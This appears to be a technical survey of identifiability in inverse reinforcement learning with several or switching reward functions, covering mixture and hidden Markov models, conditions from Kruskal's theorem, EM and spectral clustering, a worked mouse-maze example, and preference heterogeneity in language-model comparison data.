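# Identifiability of inverse reinforcement learning with several or switching reward functions

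## What is inferred, and what it means to recover it

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from a record of what it does. The agent may be an animal, a driver, a shopper or a robot arm under human control. An observer sees the agent's situations and actions, assumes that the actions served some goal, and looks for a reward function (a numerical scoring of situations and actions) that would explain the behaviour. Economists study almost the same problem, which they call dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the shared aim as inferring people's preferences from their choices over time.

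Classical inverse reinforcement learning assumes that one fixed reward function explains all of an agent's recorded behaviour. In many records, the agent wants different things at different times, so since about 2011 researchers have built models with several hidden reward functions. If a different set of reward functions, active at different moments, could have produced exactly the same behaviour, then the reward functions are not identifiable, and a good fit to the data is no evidence that the fitted rewards are the right ones.

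### A mouse in a maze

Much of this work uses the same dataset, in which ten thirsty mice moved freely for seven hours in the dark through a labyrinth with 127 nodes. A port at one end node dispensed water at most once every 90 seconds. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, explain the recordings with three goals: seeking water, returning home and exploring.

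The state s is the node where the mouse stands. At each node the mouse has up to four actions a: stay, go left, go right or turn back. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function r(s, a) gives the immediate reward, which for a thirsty mouse is high at the port and close to zero elsewhere. The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 water ten steps away counts for about 0.35 times as much as water now. The policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

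Choosing what to treat as the state is already a modelling decision. Because of the 90-second rule, a mouse that has just drunk has reason to leave the port, and a reward that depends only on the current node cannot capture this. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the reward depend on the previous node as well. Using pairs of nodes as states increases the number of states from 127 to 127² = 16,129.

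An agent that always took the best action would reveal little about its reward. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, a constant reward makes every action optimal and so fits any behaviour whatever. Most models assume a softmax policy instead, in which better actions are more probable but every action has some chance:

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

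Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where V(s) = log Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the value of being in state s. Suppose going left, going right and turning back at a junction have values 2, 1 and 0. The mouse then chooses them with probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Doubling all three values raises the probability of going left to about 87 percent, so the scale of the reward determines how consistent the mouse's choices are. Adding 5 to all three values leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on differences between the values of actions in the same state.

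The formula is compatible with at least two explanations of the mouse's inconsistency. The mouse may value variety itself, or it may always take the best action while its payoffs fluctuate in ways an observer cannot see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that, with a suitable distribution for the fluctuations, both explanations give the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories, so an observer cannot tell them apart from any recording of states and actions.

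### Three families of models

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, give the example of a driver who wants to reach the shop safely one day and rushes to a meeting on another. Their model is a trajectory-level mixture: each demonstration, meaning one recorded sequence of states and actions, follows a single intention from start to end. An intention z is one of the hidden reward functions, and its component policy π(a | s, z) is the softmax policy for that reward. If a share ρ(z) of demonstrations follows intention z, the probability of a demonstration is proportional to

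Σ_z ρ(z) ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ, z)

The transition probabilities multiply this expression too, but they are the same for every intention.

Seven hours in a labyrinth contain many changes of goal, and a switching model lets the intention change within a demonstration. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, treat the sequence of intentions as a Markov chain, so that the next intention depends only on the present one, through a table of probabilities Λ. Since nobody observes the intentions, the probability sums over every possible sequence of them:

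Σ over z₁, …, z_T of ρ(z₁) π(a₁ | s₁, z₁) ∏ₜ₌₂ Λ(zₜ | zₜ₋₁) π(aₜ | sₜ, zₜ)

If Λ never allows a change, this expression reduces to the trajectory-level mixture. The shares ρ and the table Λ together form the mixing law, the rule for how often each intention is active and how one follows another. Ke and colleagues later extended this law by letting the switching probabilities depend on the mouse's location, so a change of goal can become more likely just after a visit to the port. Sheng and colleagues did so with a small recurrent neural network whose output depends on the trajectory so far. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a model of this kind to people in repeated public-goods games, where each player decides how much to put into a common pot.

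Numerical rewards from different papers may not be directly comparable, because the papers can define V(s) differently. Zhu and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues keep the softmax choice of actions but define V(s) as the largest Q(s, b) instead of the log-sum. With four actions, the two definitions can differ by up to 1.39 at a single state for the same Q values.

Thirst, however, builds up gradually, and a third family drops the idea of separate intentions. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, write the reward at time t as a blend of K fixed maps of the maze:

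rₜ(s) = Σₖ αₖ(t) uₖ(s), with αₖ(t) = αₖ(t − 1) + Gaussian noise

Each map uₖ gives a reward for every state, and the weights αₖ(t) drift slowly. The weight on a "home" map can fall while the weight on a "water" map rises, with no single moment at which the mouse switches. The blend also has fewer unknowns than a free reward for every state at every time step. In their simulated 5 × 5 grid with 50 time steps and two maps, it needs 150 numbers instead of 1,250. Some such restriction is necessary because many sequences of rewards can fit the same behaviour once rewards may change with time. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead looks for rewards that switch as seldom as possible.

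As a simplification, the agent in all three families usually computes its long-run values as though its current reward function would never change. A mouse on its way to the water therefore takes no account of the trip home that will follow.

### Identifiable, up to what?

Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, state the standard definition of identifiability. A model assigns a probability distribution over observable data to each setting of its parameters. For the mouse, the parameters are the reward functions and the mixing law, and the observable data are trajectories. The parameters are identifiable if two different settings never give the same distribution. The definition assumes that the distribution is known exactly, as if from endless recordings, so identifiability does not depend on sample size.

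If a mouse passed some node only three times, the observer has a poor estimate of what it tends to do there. More data can fix this because, as Cao and colleagues point out, the observed frequency of each action converges on its true probability if the mouse keeps coming back. More demonstrations of the same kind cannot fix non-identifiability. Suppose that half of all demonstrations follow the water intention and half the home intention, and that each demonstration consists of one choice, left or right, at one junction. If the mouse goes left with probability 0.9 when it wants water and 0.1 when it wants to go home, an observer sees left turns half the time. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 also produce left turns half the time, so no number of further demonstrations would distinguish the two cases. Two choices per demonstration, both under the same intention, would distinguish them, because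 the mouse goes left twice in 41 percent of demonstrations if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and in 29 percent if they are 0.7 and 0.3.

Counting parameters is not a reliable test of identifiability. Allman and colleagues cite a model with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no observations. It has 14 parameters, fewer than the 15 dimensions of the space of distributions over the observations. But the distributions the model can produce fill only 13 dimensions, so the parameters are not identifiable. Allman and colleagues also argue that the strict definition of identifiability is often too demanding, because a model may fail it only at exceptional parameter settings, for instance where two components coincide. If those exceptions have measure zero, so that a setting drawn at random would almost surely miss them, the parameters are generically identifiable, which is usually enough for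 data analysis.

Data can never determine how the intentions are labelled, because swapping their names changes no prediction as long as the rewards, component policies and entries of the mixing law are swapped with them. With K intentions there are K! such relabellings, six for a mouse with three goals. Researchers assign the names "water", "home" and "explore" after looking at the fitted maps. Theorems about hidden-state models therefore establish uniqueness only up to relabelling, as *A Restricted Latent Class Hidden Markov Model for Polytomous Responses* (2025) does for its own model ("up to label swapping"). Relabelling can still complicate computation, particularly in Bayesian methods, but it loses no information about the agent. In what follows, a quantity is "identifiable" if the distribution of the data determines it uniquely apart from a stated set of harmless changes, which always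 includes relabelling.

The blend model has more freedom than this. Ashwood and colleagues note that adding a constant to the reward does not change the policy, and that doubling a map while halving its weight does not change the reward. The maps can also be recombined. A reward of a × water + b × home equals (a + b)/2 × (water + home) + (a − b)/2 × (water − home), so a quite different pair of maps, with different weights, gives the same reward at every moment. This is harmless if the goal is to recover the total reward at time t, but it matters a good deal to a neuroscientist who wants to read one map as thirst.

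### Two stages, either of which can fail

The reward functions affect the data only through the policies they produce. The inference therefore has two stages, even when a single program carries out both at once. The first is to infer the component policies and the mixing law from the data, and the second is to infer a reward from each component policy.

In the junction example with one choice per demonstration, the observer cannot separate the policies, so knowing how to turn a policy into a reward would not help. Cao and colleagues prove that every policy that gives each action a positive probability is the softmax policy of some reward. Assuming that the demonstrator seeks reward therefore rules out none of these policies unless the analyst also restricts the rewards, for example by requiring them to depend only on location.

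A method can also separate the behavior correctly by reward function without recovering the rewards themselves. If the driver labels each trip with its purpose, the problem splits, as Babeş-Vroman and colleagues observe, into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning problems with one reward each, and each of these still has its own ambiguity. A simulation by Ke and colleagues also produced correct segments without accurate rewards, but for a different reason. Their artificial agent alternated between home and a water port that gave a reward once per visit, so the true water reward depended on the previous position as well as the current one. One model let switching depend on location but assumed that reward depended only on the current position. It found the right segments on held-out data but did not recover the reward maps accurately, because its class of rewards was too narrow, not because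 the rewards were non-identifiable. The result is still a reason not to treat correct segments as evidence for correct rewards.

In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) deliberately separate grouping demonstrations from learning rewards. They argue that when one procedure does both, a failure in either task can spread to the other, and it becomes hard to tell which failed first. Their method groups demonstrations by how similar the movements are, then fits a reward to each group. This makes errors easier to locate, but similar movement is not the same as shared intention. For example, two mice heading home from opposite ends of a maze have the same intention but follow very different paths.

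Even a perfectly known policy for a single intention does not determine its reward, because potential shaping can change the reward without changing the policy. For any function Φ of the state, replacing r(s, a) with r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) adds Φ(s) to the long-run value of every action in state s, so the softmax probabilities stay the same.

This structure suggests that an analyst should separate the component policies, and decide how many intentions there are and what governs the changes between them, before turning each policy into a reward. Separating the policies is a different task when each demonstration has one intention than when intentions switch within a demonstration. Context labels (such as a task name or the time of day), behaviour in altered environments or under different discount factors, and the timing of actions may reduce any remaining ambiguity. The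 resulting rewards need testing, and anyone who has to act on them needs a rule for when several decompositions still fit.

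## Separating intentions when each demonstration has one

The people of two hypothetical towns rank four fruits, a, b, c and d, from best to worst. In Northtown, half the people rank them a > b > c > d and the other half b > a > d > c. In Southtown, half rank them a > b > d > c and the other half b > a > c > d. An observer offers each person a single menu and records the choice. In both towns, half the people offered both a and b take a, and the other half take b. Nobody takes c or d when a or b is on the menu. Half the people offered only c and d take c. The two towns therefore produce the same choice frequencies on every menu, although they have no ranking in common.

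Peter Fishburn gave this example in 1998. Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, explains that choice frequencies determine the probability that a person prefers a to b and the probability that a person prefers c to d, but not the probability that the same person does both. Caradonna and Turansick (2024), in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*, arrange the four rankings in a two-by-two table, with the order of a and b along one side and the order of c and d along the other. Choice frequencies determine only the row and column totals, so a town with a quarter of its people in each cell would also fit. This ambiguity can arise only with four or more items. Turansick proves that it arises exactly when a population contains two rankings that put the same group of items on top but order both that group and the rest differently.

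An observer can tell the towns apart by watching the same person choose from both {a, b} and {c, d}. In Northtown everyone who takes a also takes c, whereas in Southtown they take d. In a trajectory-level mixture, a demonstration corresponds to a person and an intention to a ranking, so the observer needs several choices made under one intention.

An analyst with only one choice per person can instead restrict which preferences are possible, but it is hard to guess which restrictions will work. For choices among lotteries, *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) shows that single choices determine the mixture if everyone maximises expected utility, and also under a model of disappointment aversion. They do not determine it under weighted utility, a close relative of expected utility. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) finds that joint choices from a few menus suffice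 once the analyst suitably restricts the preferences.

### How many choices per demonstration

Fishburn's townspeople always choose the same way from the same menu. An agent with a softmax policy does not, and this raises the number of choices an observer needs. Take again the mouse that goes left with probability 0.9 when it wants water and 0.1 when it wants to go home. Two choices per demonstration are enough if the observer knows that each intention has a share of one half. If the shares are unknown too, a quite different mixture matches both the single choices and the pairs:

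| Probability of | Shares 0.5 and 0.5, left with 0.9 and 0.1 | Shares 0.4 and 0.6, left with 0.990 and 0.173 |
|---|---|---|
| one left turn | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| two left turns in two choices | 0.410 | 0.410 |
| three left turns in three choices | 0.365 | 0.391 |

With two choices per demonstration, the share of the intention that favours left in such a mixture could be anything from about 0.39 to 0.61, with the left-probabilities adjusted to match.

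A third choice in each demonstration is enough to recover both left-probabilities and their shares. Any two numbers are the roots of some quadratic equation, so both left-probabilities p satisfy p² = up + v for some constants u and v. Averaging this equation over demonstrations gives 0.41 = 0.5u + v. Multiplying it by p before averaging gives 0.365 = 0.41u + 0.5v. The solution is u = 1 and v = −0.09, and the roots of p² = p − 0.09 are 0.9 and 0.1. The overall frequency of left turns then determines the shares.

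With K intentions, there are K left-probabilities and K − 1 free shares, so there are 2K − 1 unknowns. If every demonstration contains n choices at the same junction, the number of left turns can take n + 1 values, whose probabilities give n independent equations. An observer therefore needs at least 2K − 1 choices per demonstration, and Henry Teicher proved in the 1960s that this many are enough. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) shows the effect of having too few choices by fitting two components, which require three choices per unit, to simulated data with two choices per unit and with five. With two choices, the ambiguity "goes far beyond label switching", even though the analyst knows that there are two components.

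Choices with more than two options carry more information. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher, 2022) proves that (2K − 1)/(k − 1) choices suffice if every k of the K component distributions are linearly independent, so that none of the k is a weighted sum of the others. This bound is the best possible. For left-or-right choices, k cannot exceed 2, because any third distribution is a weighted sum of two different ones, and the bound reduces to 2K − 1. At a node with four actions, k can be as large as 4, and if it is, ten intentions need seven choices per demonstration instead of nineteen. If all K distributions are linearly independent, three choices are enough for any K.

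These minimum numbers assume an observer who knows the distribution exactly. With a finite sample, an observer who has only the minimum can have little evidence for telling two mixtures apart. The two mixtures in the table differ only in how often the mouse turns left three times in a row, 0.365 against 0.391, and it would take roughly 1,400 demonstrations for that gap to reach two standard errors.

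### Independent views that differ enough

A demonstration seldom repeats one choice under identical conditions. Allman and colleagues use a more general set-up in which each demonstration supplies several different observations, or views. The views must be conditionally independent, meaning that once the intention is fixed, knowing the outcome of one view doesn't help predict the outcome of another.

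Their main tool is a theorem by Joseph Kruskal about three such views. Each view has a table with one row for each of the K intentions, listing the probability of every outcome under that intention. The Kruskal rank of a table is the largest number I such that any I rows are linearly independent. If the three ranks add up to at least 2K + 2, the distribution of the views determines the tables and the shares. For two intentions the required total is 6, so three views suffice as long as the two intentions give different outcome probabilities in each view. Two views are not enough without further restrictions.

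Suppose the mouse has a third intention, exploring, under which it goes left half the time. A single choice at this junction then has the same probabilities under exploring as under an even mix of seeking water and going home. A view of one choice has rank 2, so the ranks of three such views add up to 6, but three intentions require 8. Pairs of choices distinguish exploring from the mix, because an exploring mouse goes left twice in 25 percent of cases and the mix does so in 41 percent. A view of two choices therefore has rank 3. Five choices, grouped as two, two and one, give 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, which agrees with the 2K − 1 rule for K = 3.

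Separating intentions can take fewer observations when the choices are made at different junctions than when the same choice is repeated. Allman and colleagues show that 2⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1 yes-or-no observations (⌈ ⌉ means rounding up) are enough to separate K intentions when the probabilities may differ between observations. Nine such observations are therefore enough for ten intentions, compared with nineteen repeats of a single binary choice. The result is generic, meaning that it holds for almost all values of the probabilities, and the repeated choice is one of the exceptions.

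Economists reached similar conditions for people whose hidden "types" persist over time. *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2009) shows that, in the simplest case, three periods per person are enough for identification. The observed circumstances of a choice (prices, say, or the node where a mouse stands) must take at least as many values as there are types, and a change in circumstances must change the types' choice probabilities in sufficiently different ways. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2019) applies the same logic to American households buying breakfast cereal, where the hidden variable is the set of brands a household considers. Three conditionally independent purchases per household are enough to identify this set if different sets lead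 to linearly independent patterns of purchases.

It is difficult to check whether components differ enough. Bunting (2023), in *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models*, quotes Kasahara and Shimotsu as saying that observed data cannot test their condition. Bunting instead derives it from assumptions about the agent. The condition holds if types differ in the weights they put on observed features of their situation, if payoffs fluctuate in the way that produces softmax choices, and if the environment responds to every type in the same way. The proof also requires these features to vary continuously, so it does not cover a maze with 127 separate nodes.

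### When each person answers once

Some datasets contain a single choice per person. Companies that train language models collect many comparisons in which a person picks the better of two answers to a prompt. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that one such comparison per person cannot determine how tastes vary across a population, however many people take part. The work dates from October 2025, and the version published at the AISTATS conference in May 2026 keeps the claim.

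In their model, a person's reward for an answer is β · ψ, where ψ lists the answer's features and β the person's weights on them. The person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability σ(β · (ψ₁ − ψ₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Since σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1, a population in which half the people have weights β and half have −β splits evenly on every pair, whatever β is, just as it would if everyone were indifferent between all answers.

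Offering three answers separates the two cases. If the answers differ in one feature, with values 1, 0 and −1, indifferent people pick the middle answer a third of the time. If half the people have β = 2 and half have β = −2, the middle answer gets 12 percent and each extreme gets 44. Chidambaram and colleagues take the general theorem from 2012 work by Jeremy Fox and co-authors. The theorem requires at least three options, features that vary freely around zero, tastes that are independent of which options a person sees, and a distribution of tastes without extremely heavy tails.

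The negative result applies to unrestricted distributions of tastes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that a mixture of exactly two types is generically identifiable under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, in which every item has a score and σ of the difference in scores gives the probability of preferring one item to another. Replacing equal numbers of people at β and −β with equal numbers at β′ and −β′ never changes the probabilities of binary comparisons, and an unrestricted distribution always allows such exchanges. In a population of two types, an exchange usually creates extra types, which the two-type assumption rules out, except when the population is split evenly between exactly opposite tastes.

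Chidambaram and colleagues tested the unfavourable case with three simulated personalities choosing among descriptive phrases. Two of the personalities were exact opposites, each making up 30 percent of the population, and every simulated user made one choice. Their clustering method trained a separate language model for each inferred type. After training on three-way choices, the best-matching model ranked pairs of phrases correctly 58 percent of the time for each of the opposed personalities, compared with 52 and 55 percent after training on binary choices. For the third personality, binary choices gave slightly better accuracy, at 65 percent compared with 63. Models trained with the true labels reached 71 to 77 percent. Three-way choices thus helped where the theory predicts, but recovery was still inaccurate even though the types were identifiable in principle.

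According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), anonymous comparisons also cannot determine the average reward across users, a simpler quantity than the types themselves, because a choice frequency averages probabilities, not rewards. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that forced binary choices can conceal answers that are neither yes nor no, so an apparent disagreement may reflect lasting differences between people, hidden ties, or both.

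A single three-way choice per person is enough here because the linear reward links that person's choices across all possible menus. It would not identify unrestricted component policies at one junction, because countless mixtures fit any overall action frequencies. Chidambaram and colleagues show that asking each person many binary questions also works if the questions are diverse enough, but the number of questions must grow with the number of features.

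### From separate choices to trajectories

The steps of a trajectory are not independent views, even when the intention is fixed. A mouse's current position, for example, depends on where it just was. There are two ways around this problem.

If the transition probabilities are the same for every intention, the analyst can divide them out of the probability of each trajectory. This leaves a weighted sum of products of action probabilities, the form to which Kruskal's theorem applies. Kasahara and Shimotsu assume common transitions in their three-period result. But the argument requires the analyst to compare different actions along the same sequence of states. This is impossible in a maze where each action leads to a different node, because changing an action also changes the sequence.

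The other way is to cut the trajectory at a node that it revisits. Given a mouse's fixed intention and current node, its later path is independent of its earlier one. In demonstrations where the mouse is at junction J at both step 10 and step 20, the path before step 10, the path between the two steps and the path after step 20 are therefore three conditionally independent views. Allman and colleagues use a similar grouping to apply Kruskal's theorem to models with a changing hidden state. This grouping also suggests why Kasahara and Shimotsu ask for six or more periods when each period depends on the one before. If periods 1, 3 and 5 are held at one state, periods 2, 4 and 6 can serve as the three views.

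Cutting at a junction J leaves a sample that over-represents intentions that often lead through J, so the analyst has to correct the intentions' shares. The sample also excludes any intention that never leads there. The argument also requires a complete description of the state. Because of the 90-second rule at the water port, the three paths are independent only if the state includes the time since the last drink.

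### Clustering by expectation-maximisation

In practice, researchers have a finite set of demonstrations and need an algorithm. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues proposed expectation-maximisation (EM) in 2011, a general technique for models with hidden variables. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method as clustering trajectories while inferring a reward function for each cluster. It runs as follows:

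1. Choose K, and guess a reward function and a share ρ(z) for each intention.
2. Compute the softmax policy π(a | s, z) for each reward.
3. In the E-step, calculate how probable each intention is for each demonstration. This weight is ρ(z) ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ, z), divided by the sum of the same expression over all intentions.
4. In the M-step, set each share to the average weight of its intention. Then adjust each reward so that its policy gives a higher probability to the demonstrated actions, counting every demonstration in proportion to its weight.
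5. Return to step 2, and stop when the likelihood no longer rises.

Suppose the current guess is a mixture with equal shares, in which the probability of turning left is 0.9 under the water intention and 0.1 under the home intention. A demonstration of left, left, right then has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 under the water intention and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 under the home intention. It therefore counts with weight 0.9 towards the water reward and 0.1 towards the home reward. Longer demonstrations soon push the weights close to 0 and 1. With four more left turns than right turns, the odds of the water intention are 6,561 to 1.

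Bighashdel and colleagues use a related model with neural-network rewards. For each intention, their M-step compares how often a demonstration visits each state with how often the current reward would lead the agent there. It then raises the reward of states the demonstration visits more often than expected and lowers the reward of states it visits less often, in proportion to the demonstration's weight. Their method can also add intentions as it runs, whereas Babeş-Vroman and colleagues fix the number of intentions in advance.

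Fitting rewards does not by itself make the clusters easier to separate. If the rewards are unrestricted, the best M-step sets each policy to the weighted frequencies of the demonstrated actions, because every policy that gives all actions a positive probability is the softmax policy of some reward. EM therefore remains subject to the limits on identifiability. Given demonstrations with two choices each, it would stop at one of the many equally good mixtures with shares between 0.39 and 0.61, depending on its starting values. Starting values matter even for identifiable models, since EM can converge to a local optimum.

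### A spectral alternative

In *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs*, Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2022) avoid the random start by comparing trajectories directly and clustering them before fitting a model to any cluster. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the model of states, actions and transition probabilities that inverse reinforcement learning also uses.

The method cuts each trajectory into four equal segments and keeps the second and fourth, which are nearly independent because of the gap between them. For each state-action pair, it estimates how often each next state follows, separately from each segment. It then takes the outer product of the two estimates and averages the resulting matrices over all trajectories. It uses two segments because multiplying an estimate by itself would also square its noise. The leading K eigenvectors of the average matrix span approximately the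 same space as the K true next-state distributions.

Projecting every trajectory's estimates onto this small space removes much of the noise. The method then computes the distance between each pair of trajectories, links pairs closer than a threshold, and groups the linked trajectories. These clusters can be used to initialize EM. Kausik and colleagues prove that about K²S trajectories are enough to label every trajectory correctly, where S is the number of states. This count omits logarithmic factors and constants that depend on how different the components are. Each trajectory must last about K^1.5 times the mixing time, which is the number of steps after which the agent's starting state hardly affects where it is.

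In a test on an 8 × 8 grid with two components and 1,000 trajectories, the method labelled 96.6 percent of the trajectories correctly on average, compared with 73.2 percent for EM from random starts. This comparison gives little evidence of how well the method separates intentions, because Kausik and colleagues deliberately used the same policy in both components and varied the dynamics. One component was an ordinary grid, and in the other the transitions tended to push the agent towards bad squares. In inverse reinforcement learning with several intentions, the policies differ but the environment is the same.

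A modified form of the method could still apply to intentions. The method also handles Markov chains, which have states but no actions, and different policies in the same maze produce different chains of nodes. If each action leads to a different node, leaving out the actions loses no information. The guarantee would then require that, for every pair of intentions, there is some node the mouse visits often under both and tends to leave differently under each. Kausik and colleagues also suggest adding a distance based on how often each state-action pair occurs, which differs between most policies, but they give no guarantee for it. The 96.6 percent figure may not hold for either variant, so each would need its own test.

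### When intentions overlap

Different intentions often call for the same action. A mouse at the end of a dead-end corridor has to walk out whether it wants water or its nest. In *Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Intention, Unlabeled, and Overlapping Demonstrations*, Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman (2023) use "shared pair" for a state-action pair that occurs under more than one intention, and "separability" for how well the intentions can be told apart by the states and actions they produce.

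In the E-step, an action that two intentions choose with equal probability multiplies both likelihoods by the same number, which cancels when the weights are normalized. Such steps therefore leave the weights unchanged, however many there are. With two intentions, a view consisting only of such steps has a Kruskal rank of 1 and cannot be one of the three views that the theorem needs. The number of choices on which the intentions disagree is therefore a better guide to a demonstration's value than its length.

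When two intentions produce overlapping behavior, individual demonstrations can be hard to label even if the policies are identifiable. Suppose the intentions are equally common and the mouse goes left with probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. Labeling each demonstration by the majority of three turns then mislabels 2.8 percent of them. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the error is 35 percent. Enough three-turn demonstrations still determine both policies, but no algorithm can reliably sort the individual demonstrations. Assigning each one entirely to its most likely intention would then exaggerate the difference between the fitted policies, so it is safer to keep the fractional weights from the E-step.

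Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman argue that existing methods fail to learn the underlying rewards from overlapping demonstrations. Their method also clusters, but it treats the problem as a mixture of logistic regressions. This avoids computing the constant that makes the probabilities of all possible trajectories add up to one, which is infeasible in large environments with unknown dynamics. They compared it with existing methods on four simulated robotics tasks, extended to include several intentions with set levels of separability, and on an artificial driving task that let them control separability directly. Their method did better, with the largest advantage where separability was low.

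## Separating intentions that switch within a demonstration

A mouse that can change its goal at any moment gives an observer less to work with than a mouse that keeps one goal for a whole demonstration. In the extreme case, it picks its intention afresh at every step, taking intention z with probability ρ(z) whatever it wanted before. The probability of a trajectory is then proportional to

∏ₜ Σ_z ρ(z) π(aₜ | sₜ, z)

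Here the sum over intentions is inside the product over time steps, rather than outside it as in the trajectory-level mixture. Each factor is the averaged policy π̄(a | s) = Σ_z ρ(z) π(a | s, z), so the intentions affect the data only through π̄, and any other set of policies with the same average fits equally well. If two intentions are equally common, lengthening the demonstrations no longer helps to distinguish probabilities of going left of 0.9 and 0.1 from 0.7 and 0.3, because both pairs average 0.5. A single intention would also fit equally well, since π̄ is itself the softmax policy of some reward. The behaviour alone cannot exclude any of these alternatives, though restricting the rewards may exclude some.

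This argument relies on a finite set of actions. *Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families* (2026) adapts a 2025 theorem about systems that switch between hidden regimes, each with its own law of motion. Even if the system redraws its regime independently at every step, the regimes are identifiable as long as no possible law of motion is a weighted sum of finitely many others. Bell curves meet this condition because an average of two different bell curves is never a bell curve. The condition fails for probabilities of choosing left, since averaging two of them gives another possible probability of choosing left.

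### What persistence adds

Suppose now that the mouse chooses at the same junction several times in a row. It keeps its intention from one choice to the next with probability q and otherwise changes to the other intention. If it keeps its intention, it goes left twice with probability 0.41, as before. If it changes, the probability is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Altogether,

P(LL) = 0.41q + 0.09(1 − q)

At q = 0.5 this is 0.25, the same as for a mouse that makes every choice at random with equal odds. At q = 0.9 it is 0.378, so the record contains some information about the intentions.

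Pairs of neighbouring choices are not enough to distinguish a mouse that switches intentions from one that never does. A mouse that never changes its intention and goes left with probability 0.858 or 0.142 also turns left twice in 37.8 percent of cases. To tell the two mice apart, the observer has to compare pairs of choices at different distances. For the switching mouse, the probability of two left turns g steps apart exceeds 0.25 by 0.16 × (2q − 1)^g, where 0.16 is the square of 0.4, the distance of each left-probability from the average. With q = 0.9, the excess is 0.128 for neighbouring choices and 0.102 for choices two steps apart. For the mouse that never changes its intention, it is 0.128 in both cases. The ratio 0.102/0.128 gives 2q − 1 = 0.8, and dividing 0.128 by 0.8 gives 0.16 and therefore the left-probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.

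If the intentions are not equally common, the four unknowns are the probabilities of turning left and of switching under each intention. Three consecutive choices give the frequencies of a left turn, two left turns in a row, two left turns with any choice between them, and three left turns in a row. These four frequencies are enough to determine the unknowns unless the next intention is independent of the present one.

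Intentions can be separated even when they switch often. A mouse that keeps its intention only 10 percent of the time turns left twice with probability 0.122, which is as far below 0.25 as the 0.378 at q = 0.9 is above it. Separation is difficult when q is near 0.5. At q = 0.6, the excess for choices two steps apart falls to 0.0064, and detecting it at two standard errors takes about 6,100 separate three-choice records, compared with about 24 at q = 0.9.

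### The hidden Markov theorem

The repeated choice is a small example of a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state follows a Markov chain and each output depends only on the current hidden state. Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013), in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*, prove that three consecutive outputs determine such a model up to relabelling, under these conditions:

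- The number of hidden states K is known, and the chain is stationary, so each hidden state is equally common at every step.
- The table of switching probabilities Λ has full rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the other rows (the weights may be negative).
- The output distributions of the K hidden states are linearly independent.

The proof applies Kruskal's theorem to three views, which are the outputs at three consecutive steps. These outputs are conditionally independent given the intention at the middle step. The table for the middle view lists the output distributions. Each row of the table for the last view is an average of those distributions, weighted by a row of Λ, and the table for the first view has the same form with the chain run backwards. Because Λ has full rank and the output distributions are linearly independent, all three tables have rank K. The ranks sum to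 3K, which is at least the required 2K + 2 when there are two or more intentions, so Kruskal's theorem yields the tables. Linear independence also means that only one set of weights can produce each row of the last table, and those weights are the entries of Λ.

With two intentions, Λ lacks full rank only if its rows are equal, which is the case of independent redraws. With more than two, the observer may be able to recover the policies for some intentions but not others. *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov models* (Alexandrovich, Holzmann and Leister, 2014) gives examples. A similar case in the maze would be a mouse that explores for long stretches but, whenever it is not exploring, chooses afresh between water and home at every step with fixed probabilities. The rows of Λ for water and home are then identical, and the observer can recover the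 exploring policy but only the average of the other two.

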